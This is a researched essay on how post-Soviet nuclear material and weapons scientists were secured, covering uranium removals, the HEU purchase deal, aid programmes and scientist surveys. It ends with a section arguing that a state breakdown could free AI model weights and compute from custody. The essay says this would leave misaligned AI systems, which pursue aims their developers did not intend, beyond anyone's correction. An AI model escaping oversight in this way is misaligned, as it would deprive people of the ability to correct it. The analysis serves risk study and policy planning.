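In 1994 a warehouse at the Ulba metallurgy plant in eastern Kazakhstan held about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU), enriched to roughly 90%. The Soviet navy had intended it as fuel for its Alfa-class submarines. It was poorly guarded and documented. A former employee recruited staff at the same plant to steal low-enriched uranium. Russian officials did not want the HEU back, and some described it as waste.

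It contained about 540 kg of uranium-235, almost 22 of the IAEA's significant quantities. That is more than 50 times the amount police worldwide are known to have recovered from thieves of Soviet material.

The American and Kazakh governments agreed to remove the uranium, and kept the plan secret so that nobody else would try to get it first. President Clinton signed a classified order on 7 October 1994. A team of 31 specialists worked 12-hour days in the plant from 14 October to 11 November. They repacked the uranium from 1,032 containers into 448 that were fit for transport. Some of it was mixed with beryllium, which is toxic.

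Bad weather delayed the flight, and the lorries drove to the airport through ice and sleet. Two or three C-5 transport aircraft, depending on the account, flew the uranium non-stop to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, taking about 20 hours and refuelling three times in the air. The uranium then went to a government site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The White House announced the operation on 23 November.

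Kazakhstan received about $20 million in Nunn–Lugar funds and some non-cash help for its uranium. Vladimir Shkolnik, who ran the country's atomic agency, valued the compensation at $30 million and said that it included medical equipment, computers and vehicles. These figures amount to $33,000 to $50,000 per kilogram, before the cost of the team and the aircraft. *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy* (Lee 2006) cites a review that found that securing a kilogram of bomb material in place, mostly in Russia, cost an average of $5,300 in 2005. But buying the uranium was a permanent solution, whereas a vault in Russia needed guards, electricity and repairs every year.

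Kazakhstan let the United States fly its uranium out because it had renounced nuclear weapons, wanted Western investment and had no use for the material. The United States could not repeat this in Russia, which wanted to keep its material and would never have let foreign aircraft collect it. The method did work for smaller stocks elsewhere. A similar operation took about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium from Georgia to Britain in 1998, and three shipments removed 234 kg from Ukraine by March 2012. The Ukrainian uranium went to Russia, where its safety depended on Russian guards.

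Another operation in Kazakhstan, Operation Groundhog, dealt with plutonium that Soviet nuclear tests had left in abandoned shafts at the Semipalatinsk test site. Between 2000 and 2003 it covered 26 areas of the site containing about 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 12 significant quantities.

### Turning bomb uranium into reactor fuel

The largest reduction in the Soviet stockpile came from a commercial contract that was separate from the Nunn–Lugar aid. On 24 October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. He then promoted the idea to American officials. The American and Russian governments signed an agreement in February 1993, and in January 1994 a Russian state company, Tenex, and the United States Enrichment Corporation signed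 a 20-year contract, which they valued at $12 billion.

Under the agreement, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of HEU in its own plants and ship the result to America as material for reactor fuel. Mixing one tonne of 90% enriched uranium with 27 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.7% uranium-235, produces 28 tonnes at about 3.9%. That is suitable for a power reactor, and reversing the process would require an enrichment plant.

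Russia could process only 6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for delivery in 1995, and the first two shipments arrived that June. The last left St Petersburg in late 2013 and reached Baltimore on 10 December. By then Russia had turned the 500 tonnes into more than 14,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which for years fuelled about a tenth of American electricity generation. Budjeryn and colleagues put total US payments at $8 billion.

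The 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are described as the equivalent of some 20,000 nuclear weapons, a figure calculated by dividing the total by 25 kg per weapon, not by counting warheads. The uranium amounted to about 40% of Podvig's estimate of all the highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union had made, and no other programme came close to removing so much. The programme worked because Russia earned money from every tonne, which gave Minatom a reason to keep the deliveries going even when relations between the two governments were poor.

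The purchase had weaknesses. It covered an average of 25 tonnes a year, so most of the uranium stayed in Russian stores for a decade or more. Moving it out of storage and through blending plants probably also created some opportunities for theft. In 2015 Vladimir Mikerin, the head of Tenex's American subsidiary, pleaded guilty to receiving more than $2 million in corrupt payments connected with Russian nuclear contracts.

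### Three expensive buildings

Many Soviet missiles ran on heptyl, a liquid fuel, and scrapping them left Russia with large stocks of it. The Pentagon agreed to help dispose of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn. In April 1995 it hired an American company, Thiokol, to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk that would turn the heptyl into industrial solvent. In February 2002 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they had used the fuel and oxidiser for commercial space launches, which left the plant with nothing to process. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, the project had cost $95.5 million.

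In April 1997 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract for a second plant, which would have burned solid rocket fuel but was never built. The site moved from Perm to Votkinsk, and Russia stopped the project because it could not obtain the land. The project cost $99.7 million. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) says that these two failures exposed weak management, and that the Pentagon tightened its controls after 2003. Both projects depended on something that only Russia could provide, and the Pentagon spent heavily without making sure that Russia would provide it.

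The third building, a store at the Mayak complex for material from dismantled warheads, did open. In 1992 Russian negotiators said that a lack of such storage was the main obstacle to dismantling warheads. The United States agreed to help build a store the size of the Pentagon and capped its contribution at half the estimated cost, or $275 million. Russia did not pay its half, and by January 2003 the United States planned to spend $385 million on a smaller version with room for about 25,000 containers.

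Christoff expected the storage facility to be complete in 2004, but Russia did not put any material in it until July 2006, 14 years after asking for it. Russia dismantled warheads without it in the meantime, and by September 2001 had sold the United States diluted uranium equivalent to 5,000 warheads. Either the shortage of storage had been less serious than the negotiators claimed, or the plutonium from those warheads spent years in worse buildings.

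In 2005 Swiss police arrested Yevgeny Adamov, who had run Minatom from 1998 to 2001, on American charges that he had diverted $9 million from Energy Department security projects. Switzerland sent him to Russia, where a court convicted him of fraud and later suspended his prison sentence.

### What the counts can show

Destroying submarines and missile silos reduced the number of weapons Russia could fire at the United States, which was a good reason to pay for it, but it did little to keep bomb material away from thieves. It may even have slightly increased the risk of theft for a time. A warhead on a missile is in a silo under military guard, while the plutonium and uranium from a dismantled warhead go to a store or a factory, the kind of place from which people did steal. *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002), a collection of essays by specialists, lists the growing stocks of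 material from dismantled weapons among the things likely to increase the risk of theft.

The tonnage of secured material is a better measure, but it still measures the work done instead of the thefts prevented. Suppose the programme protects half of a country's uranium. The official figure is 50% whether thieves would have targeted only the protected half, in which case the programme prevented every theft, or only the other half, in which case it prevented none. Lee notes that American agencies rarely tried to measure results directly, for example by counting the attempts that the new equipment had stopped.

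The few known attempts do not settle whether the security upgrades prevented theft. In 2003 Russian officials told a visiting delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences that there had been three failed attempts to steal fissile material since 1996, all foiled by the FSB. One was probably a 1998 plan by staff at a nuclear plant in the Chelyabinsk region to take 18.5 kg of HEU. Lee thinks the site was Chelyabinsk-70, where security upgrades had been under way for three years. The FSB had an obvious interest in taking the credit, but if its account is accurate, informers stopped the theft before the new cameras and detectors could have done so.

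Lee also offers two explanations for the decline in thefts other than American aid. Russia's economy had grown by about 6.5% a year since 1998, and by 2002 nuclear research staff earned an average of $209 a month, against a national average of $146. The FSB had also tightened its control of the closed cities. Like most of the American upgrades, both changes came after the kilogram-sized seizures had stopped. The academy concluded only that the new systems "may have contributed" to the fall in attempts.

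### Objections to the aid

The libertarian Cato Institute complained early on that the programme's projects had achieved very little and that some, such as housing for former Soviet officers, had little to do with proliferation. The first complaint soon became outdated as missiles and silos were destroyed. The institute's more serious argument was that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. If Russia would have spent $100 million on scrapping missiles and the United States pays instead, Russia can spend that money on something else.

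Whether that happened depends on what Russia would have paid for by itself. START required it to scrap several hundred missiles and bombers, so it would have had to pay for at least some of that work anyway. The critics are probably right on this point. When the umbrella agreement ended in 2013, Russia took over the cost of eliminating missiles.

The argument that aid freed Russian money for other uses is much weaker for security work. Russia did not pay its share of the Mayak store, and its officials said they could not afford to maintain the cameras and detectors that the Americans had installed, so Russia probably would not have bought that equipment itself. The United States also provided much of the aid as equipment or as work by American contractors, which Russia could not divert to Chechnya. Even if the aid did free some Russian money, the United States still benefited, because each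 destroyed missile could no longer reach an American city.

Sokolski and Riisager make the related complaint that the United States monitored its aid to Russian weapons institutes so poorly that the aid could in some cases have helped Russia maintain its ability to make weapons. They give no example of a weapon that American money paid for. They also point out that Russia went on selling nuclear and missile technology to Iran during these years. This is a harder problem, because locks and detectors stop employees from stealing but can't stop the government from selling. Cutting off the aid would have put pressure on Moscow, but it would also have left Russian uranium less secure.

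Another objection is that the United States paid more each time Russia failed to pay, so Russian officials could reasonably conclude that they did not need to budget for this work. At Mayak, planned US spending rose from $275 million to $385 million. By 2001 the Energy Department planned to spend another $171 million to keep its security equipment in Russia working. At Shchuchye, where the United States was helping to build a plant to destroy chemical weapons, Russia had provided $25 million of the $750 million it was supposed to contribute.

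The usual defence of American funding is that Russia was nearly bankrupt and that Americans would also suffer if someone stole the plutonium. This is a good reason to pay for guarding bomb material, because nobody in Moscow would have believed an American threat to leave it unprotected. It is a weaker reason to pay for construction projects, which could have waited. The Pentagon could have refused to start on the Mayak store until Russia had deposited its half. The argument also doesn't fully explain why Russia still underfunded its own nuclear security after 2000, when it had the money.

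### The end of cooperation

Some agreements between the United States and Russia broke down well before relations between the two governments did. In July 2003 the United States announced that it would not renew its agreements with Russia on disposing of plutonium and on creating civilian jobs in the nuclear cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2003) attributes the decision to a dispute over liability, meaning who pays if something goes wrong.

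The main break began in October 2012, when Russia announced that it did not want to extend the umbrella agreement of 1992. The agreement expired in June 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one that still allowed work on protecting nuclear material. Budjeryn and colleagues suggest that Russia's improved security was a reason to rethink the relationship between donor and recipient. By then Russia no longer needed the money, and the old terms gave foreigners access to secret sites in return for it.

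Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 ended most of the remaining cooperation. In March the United States suspended several joint working groups. On 16 December Russia terminated the new arrangement and stopped American work at most of its nuclear sites. A few projects in other countries survived. In September 2016 the two governments worked together to return 61 kg of spent HEU fuel from Poland to Russia.

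In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium. The combined amount was enough for about 17,000 weapons. The agreement did not take effect until July 2011, because the two countries had to renegotiate the disposal methods. President Putin suspended it in October 2016, citing hostile American actions. By then the American plant that was supposed to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel was years behind schedule, and the US government cancelled it in 2018.

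In October 2025 Russia's parliament voted to withdraw from the agreement, and Putin signed the law the same month. Neither country is now bound by treaty to dispose of the 34 tonnes. As of October 2026, no publicly known agreement allows Americans to work on security at Russian nuclear sites.

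## Surveys of weapons scientists and a test of grants

New fences and uranium shipments could not secure scientists' knowledge. Researchers could not use an inventory to tell whether that knowledge had leaked, so they had to ask scientists whether they would pass it on, and then look for those who had.

### Pay and the wish to leave

Glenn Schweitzer was the first director of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental body in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower* (2000), he reports that senior Russian scientists earned less than $50 a month in 1992. He describes a Moscow institute, once part of the anti-missile programme, whose staff fell from more than 10,000 to 2,500. Even the institute's managers went three years without pay, and it stayed open by renting four floors to Chinese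 leather and fur traders.

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration who had studied the closed cities through the 1990s, produced the first detailed statistics on the weapons workforce. For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), he surveyed staff in five nuclear cities, including the two with weapons laboratories, and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev.

In the nuclear cities, more than 62% of employees earned under $50 a month, 58% of the experts had taken second jobs, and 89% said their living conditions had got worse since 1992. The missile specialists were somewhat better off, with 28% holding second jobs and 67% reporting a decline in living conditions, but they were more likely to want to leave. A quarter of them wanted to emigrate, and 21% said they would work in another country's military industry, whereas only 14% of the nuclear experts wanted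 to work abroad.

So the people under the most financial pressure were not the most likely to want to go. The comparison is rough because the two groups were asked slightly different questions. It may also matter that the missile cities were open or near open cities, so their residents probably found it easier to imagine moving.

Wanting to work abroad is also very different from wanting to arm North Korea, and most of the 14% may have been thinking of Germany or California. Tikhonov's closest measure of the dangerous group in the nuclear cities was the 6% who were interested in moving to "any place at all". One respondent saw no moral problem, saying that "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing".

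### Asking about rogue states

In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. They asked directly about working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) report that one-fifth would consider working in one of these "rogue states".

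Minatom refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey covers scientists whose work could be useful for weapons but not the people who designed and built Soviet nuclear warheads. Tikhonov's figures are the better guide for those people.

The survey's main purpose was to find out whether Western aid worked. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, says that half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been refused, and 38% had never applied. Among grant recipients, 12% would consider moving to a rogue state, compared with 25% of the other respondents. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

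These two figures average about 18.5%, slightly below the 21% that Ball gave for the whole sample in the same lecture, so she presumably counted a few answers differently. The 13-point difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. With about 300 people in each group, its margin of error is about 6 points either way, or somewhat more if scientists at the same institute tend to think alike.

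It is harder to say that the grants caused the gap. Scientists who apply for Western money are more likely to read English, know colleagues abroad and hope for a career in open science, and such scientists would probably not want to work in Iran even without a grant. Comparing grant holders with refused applicants would be fairer, since both groups wanted Western money. But there were only about 72 refused applicants, too few for a precise estimate, and the groups would still have differed because reviewers presumably turned down the weaker proposals.

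Ball and Gerber had a useful comparison in Russian grants, which also go to people good and energetic enough to win them. If Western grants merely picked out able scientists, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper with the same title as the lecture, reports that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in rogue states. This makes selection by ability a less likely explanation but does not rule out selection by attitude to the West.

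The survey also had an interested sponsor, since the American government paid for it through its ISTC programme to evaluate its own aid. Grant holders who knew or guessed this had a reason to give the answer that would please the donor. The percentages for both groups could also be too low because some people will not admit to a stranger that they would consider such a job.

More reassuringly, older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less likely to consider working for a rogue state. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than others. A later analysis of the same 602 people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists were less likely to feel a social responsibility for how others used their work. But most young scientists in 2002 had never worked on a Soviet weapon, so the people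 most willing to go tended to have the least expertise to offer.

### The people who went

The best-known attempt to leave came from Miass, one of Tikhonov's missile cities. In 1992 the Russian authorities took a large group of missile experts from the city off a plane about to leave Moscow for Pyongyang. Some of them had apparently visited North Korea beforehand to look at the conditions. In their introduction to Tikhonov, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal call this the only known attempt by a large group to cross the border, and say that no concrete evidence of other cases had emerged by 2001. They also mention unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban in 2000.

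Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999) collected most of the other evidence, which concerns Iran's attempts to recruit biologists. It relied heavily on a December 1998 *New York Times* investigation, in which Russian scientists said that Iran had offered jobs paying up to $5,000 a month. At the time, even senior Russian biologists were owed salaries that averaged $100 a month. Most scientists turned the offers down, but interviewees said that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. An Iranian opposition group later named a general who it said had signed up Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. The group wanted to discredit the government in Tehran, so its claim needs more support.

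Some scientists looked for a buyer and found none. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He received no reply. Like Smirnov at Luch, he seems to have been ready to sell before he knew of any customer.

In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet in which a Hong Kong company claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts willing to work abroad for reasonable pay. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them.

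A more serious nuclear case became public in November 2011, when the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. A member state had told the agency that he had worked for much of his career with the same explosives technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Newspapers identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. He denied being a nuclear scientist.

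These numbers are very small compared with the number of people who could have gone. Schweitzer says American officials in the early 1990s worried about roughly 500 people (200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists). He thought this was far too low, and estimated that about 60,000 people had hands-on experience that a weapons programme would want, including 20,000 from the nuclear complex.

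If a fifth of those 60,000 had been willing to work in a rogue state, 12,000 people would have been willing. Perhaps ten documented cases got as far as working abroad. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, fewer than one in ten of the supposedly willing people would have gone. Schweitzer guesses that several hundred of the 4,084 Russian researchers on longer contracts abroad in 1996 were in countries that worried the West, but he does not claim that they were working on weapons.

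Being willing to "consider" a job in Iran is therefore a poor predictor of taking one. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, argue that a simple model of supply and demand leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. Russia, for example, could stop people who knew state secrets from leaving. Tucker points out that few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends for an alien culture, even for much more money. Schweitzer, who knew many of these scientists personally, thought that few of those still in sensitive laboratories would respond to a foreign approach without official permission.

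Many scientists instead escaped poverty by leaving weapons work for other jobs. Obolensk lost 54% of its staff and 28% of its doctorate holders between 1990 and 1996, and Schweitzer says that tens of thousands of weapons specialists left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. He estimates that more than 95% of the researchers who looked for a new profession stayed in Russia. Most of those who emigrated seem to have gone to rich countries. A Pentagon adviser told Tucker that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet bioweapons programme, had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, although nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking such weapons. Pikayev, quoted in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), likewise said that the scientists known to have left the closed cities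 had gone to the West.

The count of known cases misses people who helped without moving. A scientist could keep his job in Russia and quietly answer a foreign programme's questions by email or fax, which Tucker called "moonlighting by modem". The security services would have noticed if he had left, but they might not have noticed a weekly email. Others could do the work during short official visits, which Schweitzer thought the most likely route for information to leak.

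### How much one person can carry

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two American scholars of biological weapons, doubt the worst fears about emigration for a different reason. They argue that weapons skill depends on teamwork and hands-on practice, so a single emigrant takes little of it with him. People learn this kind of skill, called tacit knowledge, by working for years beside someone who has it, and they cannot fully write it down. On this view, a scientist who arrives in a new country without his colleagues, technicians and old equipment will find that much of what he used to do no longer works.

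The organisation of the Russian nuclear complex supports this. *Stewards and Custodians* (Bukharin, 1999) describes small teams of experts that had formed over many years to solve particular technical problems and that trained newcomers on the job. Minatom listed more than 100 positions and areas of expertise that it had to preserve. A similar American list separates detonators, firing sets, fuses, cables, neutron generators and gas systems, and someone who had spent a career on one of these could not have built the rest of a warhead.

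At Russia's Arzamas-16, the share of researchers under 30 fell from 10.4% in 1985 to 0.8% in 1994, and managers feared that much of the complex's competence would be lost when the older generation retired. Their fear also suggests that archives and blueprints were not enough to preserve it.

Evidence from open science is weaker but fits the argument. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran studied the Soviet scientists who moved to the United States after the collapse. This was the country's largest sudden influx of scientific personnel since the Second World War. They found little evidence that it made scientists already in America more productive. One reason may be that the newcomers competed with them for jobs and journal space, which would not happen in a weapons programme short of experts.

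Schweitzer replies that the people hiring had seldom wanted someone who could build a whole bomb. Most countries of concern already had leaders for their programmes, many of them trained at elite American and European universities. They lacked specialists who could solve particular problems, especially in turning a device or a germ into a working weapon. His example is a group of engineers at a former bioweapons laboratory near Moscow who had learned to spray bacteria in droplets small enough to inhale. They were using the technique on rats and mice for medical research, but it also solved the problem that stops many would-be makers of biological weapons.

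If the IAEA's information was right, Danilenko fits this reply well. He knew one difficult technique, went to a country that had its own scientists and laboratories, and stayed for about six years, long enough to train people. The Miass experts would have met the objection differently, by travelling as a team.

An emigrating bioweapons scientist can also take samples with him, as well as knowledge. Tucker notes that a thumbnail-sized vial would hold enough dried anthrax spores to start a culture, and that border checks would almost certainly miss it. In 1984, when Soviet security was at its tightest, a scientist named Anisimov reportedly took a drug-resistant strain of tularemia from a military laboratory to his next job to use for his doctorate. A strain like this takes other people years to develop, and its new owner does not need to know how they did it. Nuclear scientists had no equivalent,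 because kilograms of uranium are much harder to obtain and carry than spores.

The argument about tacit knowledge is therefore strongest for a terrorist group or a government starting from nothing, and weaker for more capable employers. It also suggests that governments were more dangerous suppliers than individuals, since a government can send whole teams with their equipment. An article summarised by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, makes this case for nuclear weapons and missiles. It argues that states without tacit knowledge depend on suppliers such as Pakistan, and that the United States should concentrate on influencing them.

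### Paying scientists to stay

Western governments set up the ISTC in 1992, when newspapers were predicting a mass exodus of weapons scientists. Its members eventually included the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Russia and several other former Soviet republics. It matched Soviet experts with Western money. Scientists received about $400 to $700 a month while they worked on civilian projects, which usually lasted one or two years.

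By 1999 the ISTC had spent nearly $190 million, and 17,800 scientists were receiving its grants. Only 1,055 of them were biologists, because the donors had at first concentrated on nuclear and missile experts. Bukharin counted about 7,000 leading researchers from the nuclear complex in ISTC projects in 1998. He noted that the projects mainly reached senior scientists, not the engineers and factory workers, whom Schweitzer thought foreign programmes wanted most.

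Iran reportedly offered $5,000 a month, 7 to 12 times what the ISTC paid. The ISTC did not have to match that offer, because a scientist could take its money without leaving home, breaking the law or ending his career in open science.

The projects' short duration was a weakness. Russian and Western officials had expected the crisis to last only a few years, after which a recovering economy would provide jobs. Schweitzer says that most projects focused too much on basic research to interest businesses, and that many ended when the grant did.

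The ISTC ran longer than its founders had planned. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports more than 2,700 projects, over $850 million in grants and about 76,000 scientists, most of them Russian. That is about $11,200 per scientist over 17 years, including equipment, equal to roughly one to two years of stipends.

In 1994 the US Energy Department started a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which connected scientists in the former Soviet Union with American national laboratories and companies. The aim was to turn the scientists' research into products that would create lasting jobs. In 1998 the department added the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which tried to bring civilian employers to the closed cities. GAO reported that businesses were reluctant to invest in these cities because they were remote, access was restricted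 and weapons scientists had never worked for commercial firms. The agreement behind the Nuclear Cities Initiative was one of those that lapsed in 2003 over liability.

Auditors criticised the department's older programme twice. In 1999 they found that the programme had spent 63% of its money in the United States, according to a summary by Internet Scout, and that some of the scientists it supported were still working on Russian weapons. GAO also warned Congress that year that the department might have given Russian scientists information with military uses.

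The second audit, in December 2007, examined who had received the money. The department said it had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. GAO reviewed 97 projects involving about 6,450 of them, and more than half of those scientists did not claim any experience with weapons. Some were too young to have had any. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that about 15% of the scientists in the sample were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West.

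American money was thus helping Russian and Ukrainian institutes stay in business, including some that did sensitive work. Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some of these institutes supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, and that some members of Congress asked whether the programme was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. GAO recommended stricter checks on scientists' backgrounds and a plan for ending the programme.

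The department could fairly have replied that projects need technicians and junior staff, and that secrecy gave weapons scientists a reason not to describe their past on a foreign form, but this would hardly explain a majority. If, as in the 2007 figures, a similar share of Ball and Gerber's grant holders had no useful weapons knowledge, then part of the fall in willingness they measured was among people whose departure would have done little harm.

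These audits covered the Energy Department, and their findings may not apply to the ISTC, which had its own rules and its own staff in Moscow.

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC, and in June 2011 his government said it would leave by 2015. Russian officials argued that the centre had finished its work, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and the state was again paying for science. They had also long disliked its tax-free status, and the security agencies suspected it of helping foreign spies. The fate of some 342 projects was uncertain for nine months before Russia agreed that they could finish. Russian scientists had strongly supported the centre, but their influence had declined so much since Soviet times that their support made no difference.

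The Russian state now watches its scientists much more closely than it could in the 1990s. A commentator in The Moscow Times (2026) writes that Russia regularly prosecutes scientists for treason over routine work such as publishing internationally or cooperating with foreign colleagues.

### The Soros grants

None of the aid programmes for weapons scientists chose recipients in a way that allowed a clean measurement of the aid's effect, but a private programme for other Soviet scientists did. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years to save Soviet science. He founded the International Science Foundation, which began in 1993 by giving $500 each to leading researchers. Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, and it did so within four months of the announcement. This left no time for expert reviews, so the foundation gave the grant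 to every applicant who had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988.

Applicants also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Few would have exceeded the income limit. The average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, so the $500 grant was worth more than a year and a half's pay. Some scientists remembered earning as little as $7 a month.

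The economist Ina Ganguli realised that the three-paper rule had created something close to an experiment. She used it in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) to study the effect of the grants, which went to more than 28,000 scientists. Simply comparing scientists who did and did not receive grants would be misleading, for the same reason as in Ball and Gerber's survey. Better scientists were more likely to get grants and would probably have published more anyway.

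The cutoff offers a way around this problem. A chemist with three qualifying papers received $500, while a colleague with two received nothing. Whether someone had two papers or three could depend on how quickly an editor answered a letter, so the two chemists were probably much alike. If later output rises smoothly with the number of earlier papers but jumps between two and three, the money is the most likely cause of the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

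Ganguli's second method, called difference-in-differences, compares how each group changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists just above the cutoff went from 0.6 papers a year before the grant to 0.5 afterwards, while those just below it went from 0.4 to 0.1. Both groups published less because Russian science was collapsing. But the first group's output fell by 0.1 papers a year and the second's by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the grant is 0.2 papers a year. Comparing changes removes the difference in output that existed before the grant.

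Scientists could not qualify by quickly writing another paper, because only work published before the announcement counted. One weakness of the method is that papers come in whole numbers. Someone with three papers had published 50% more than someone with two, so the groups on either side of the cutoff were less alike than they would have been if the foundation had scored applicants out of a thousand. The second method helps with this if the two groups would have declined at the same rate without the grants.

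Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff, made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and had long-lasting effects. These effects were large for the money spent: at $500 each, the individual grants cost about $14 million, less than 2% of what the ISTC spent. Studies of research grants in rich countries usually find small effects, probably because a scientist who misses one grant can get another. Scientists in Russia in 1993 had hardly any other source of funding.

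In a 2011 draft, Ganguli reports that the $500 grants did most to keep people in science outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and there were fewer other jobs, but reduced emigration only in Moscow. The grants could have increased emigration instead, because a year's pay in cash could buy plane tickets as well as feed a family at home.

The foundation gave another $1,000 to the teams of the top-ranked scientists. The team leaders published more and then seem to have become more likely to emigrate, not less, probably because continued success at home kept foreign jobs open to them. Programmes for weapons scientists also paid for research, equipment and conference trips, so they may have helped some of the people they were meant to keep at home find jobs abroad, though presumably in the West.

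Ganguli's results provide little direct evidence about weapons experts, because she studied basic researchers, mostly in the Academy of Sciences and similar institutes. A warhead designer whose work was secret would have struggled to show three papers in open journals. Those of her subjects who emigrated went mainly to the United States, Israel and Europe, so her results cannot show what would have stopped someone from going to Iran. She also traced people through the addresses on their published papers. A scientist who secretly joined a foreign weapons programme would have stopped publishing, and would presumably have looked in her data like someone who had left science.

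Keeping people in science is also less clearly a benefit when they know how to make weapons. A missile engineer who starts selling furniture will gradually lose his skills, which may be better for the West than a grant that keeps him in practice. Schweitzer, however, saw a danger in people leaving their institutes, because they became much harder to track.

Ganguli's study makes Ball and Gerber's interpretation more plausible, because it shows that a small amount of Western money could change Russian scientists' career choices even when selection could not explain the result. But the effect depended on how poor the scientists were. By 2002, when Ball and Gerber began their survey, nuclear research staff earned an average of $209 a month, and $500 would have been about ten weeks' pay.

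## The argument from the Soviet case to artificial intelligence

Many writers compare AI with nuclear weapons, but very few apply the Soviet collapse itself to AI, and no well-known work seems to set out the whole argument. It has five steps:

1. Custody of a dangerous thing depends on paid staff, enforced laws, a supply of electricity, and surveillance of the people who can reach it.
2. A state that breaks down can no longer provide these.
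3. The dangerous thing outlasts its guards.
4. Its new holders escape the oversight that the old ones faced.
5. If the thing is an AI system, fewer people can then notice and correct it when it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

For AI, the dangerous things are the weights of powerful models, the compute (specialised chips and data centres) that runs them, and the people who know how to build such models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

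If all five steps hold, a breakdown in a country with advanced AI makes a disaster more likely, and other governments should plan for such a breakdown before it happens. The Nunn–Lugar law came only two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Testing the argument on the Soviet record

The Soviet collapse showed that custody depends on pay, law, electricity and surveillance, but countries that had all four have also guarded bomb material badly. Bunn describes a foreign site that an American team visited some time between 2005 and 2010. It held enough HEU to fall into the highest official risk category but had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or cameras. In 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of HEU. One group got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, shot a worker in the emergency control centre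 and left without the guards confronting them. South Africa was not breaking down at the time, so some of the risk that people associate with a collapsing state already exists in stable ones.

A breakdown also does not remove every protection at once. Russia paid its nuclear workers late but did pay them, and the power cuts of 1998 affected only some sites. The warhead custodians kept working, even in Ukraine after they had switched allegiance. The plants that held uranium and plutonium had relied more on the secret police, so they lost more protection when it weakened.

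Other nuclear states have gone through turmoil without losing a warhead, as far as anyone knows. Bunn mentions a 1961 revolt by French generals in Algeria, when it was unclear which side the men in charge of a nuclear test device would obey, and someone drove its core across the desert in a small Citroën. In China in the 1960s, radical factions among the custodians reportedly fought others for control of key nuclear facilities. These cases are few and poorly documented, but they suggest that custodians of complete weapons tend to keep them.

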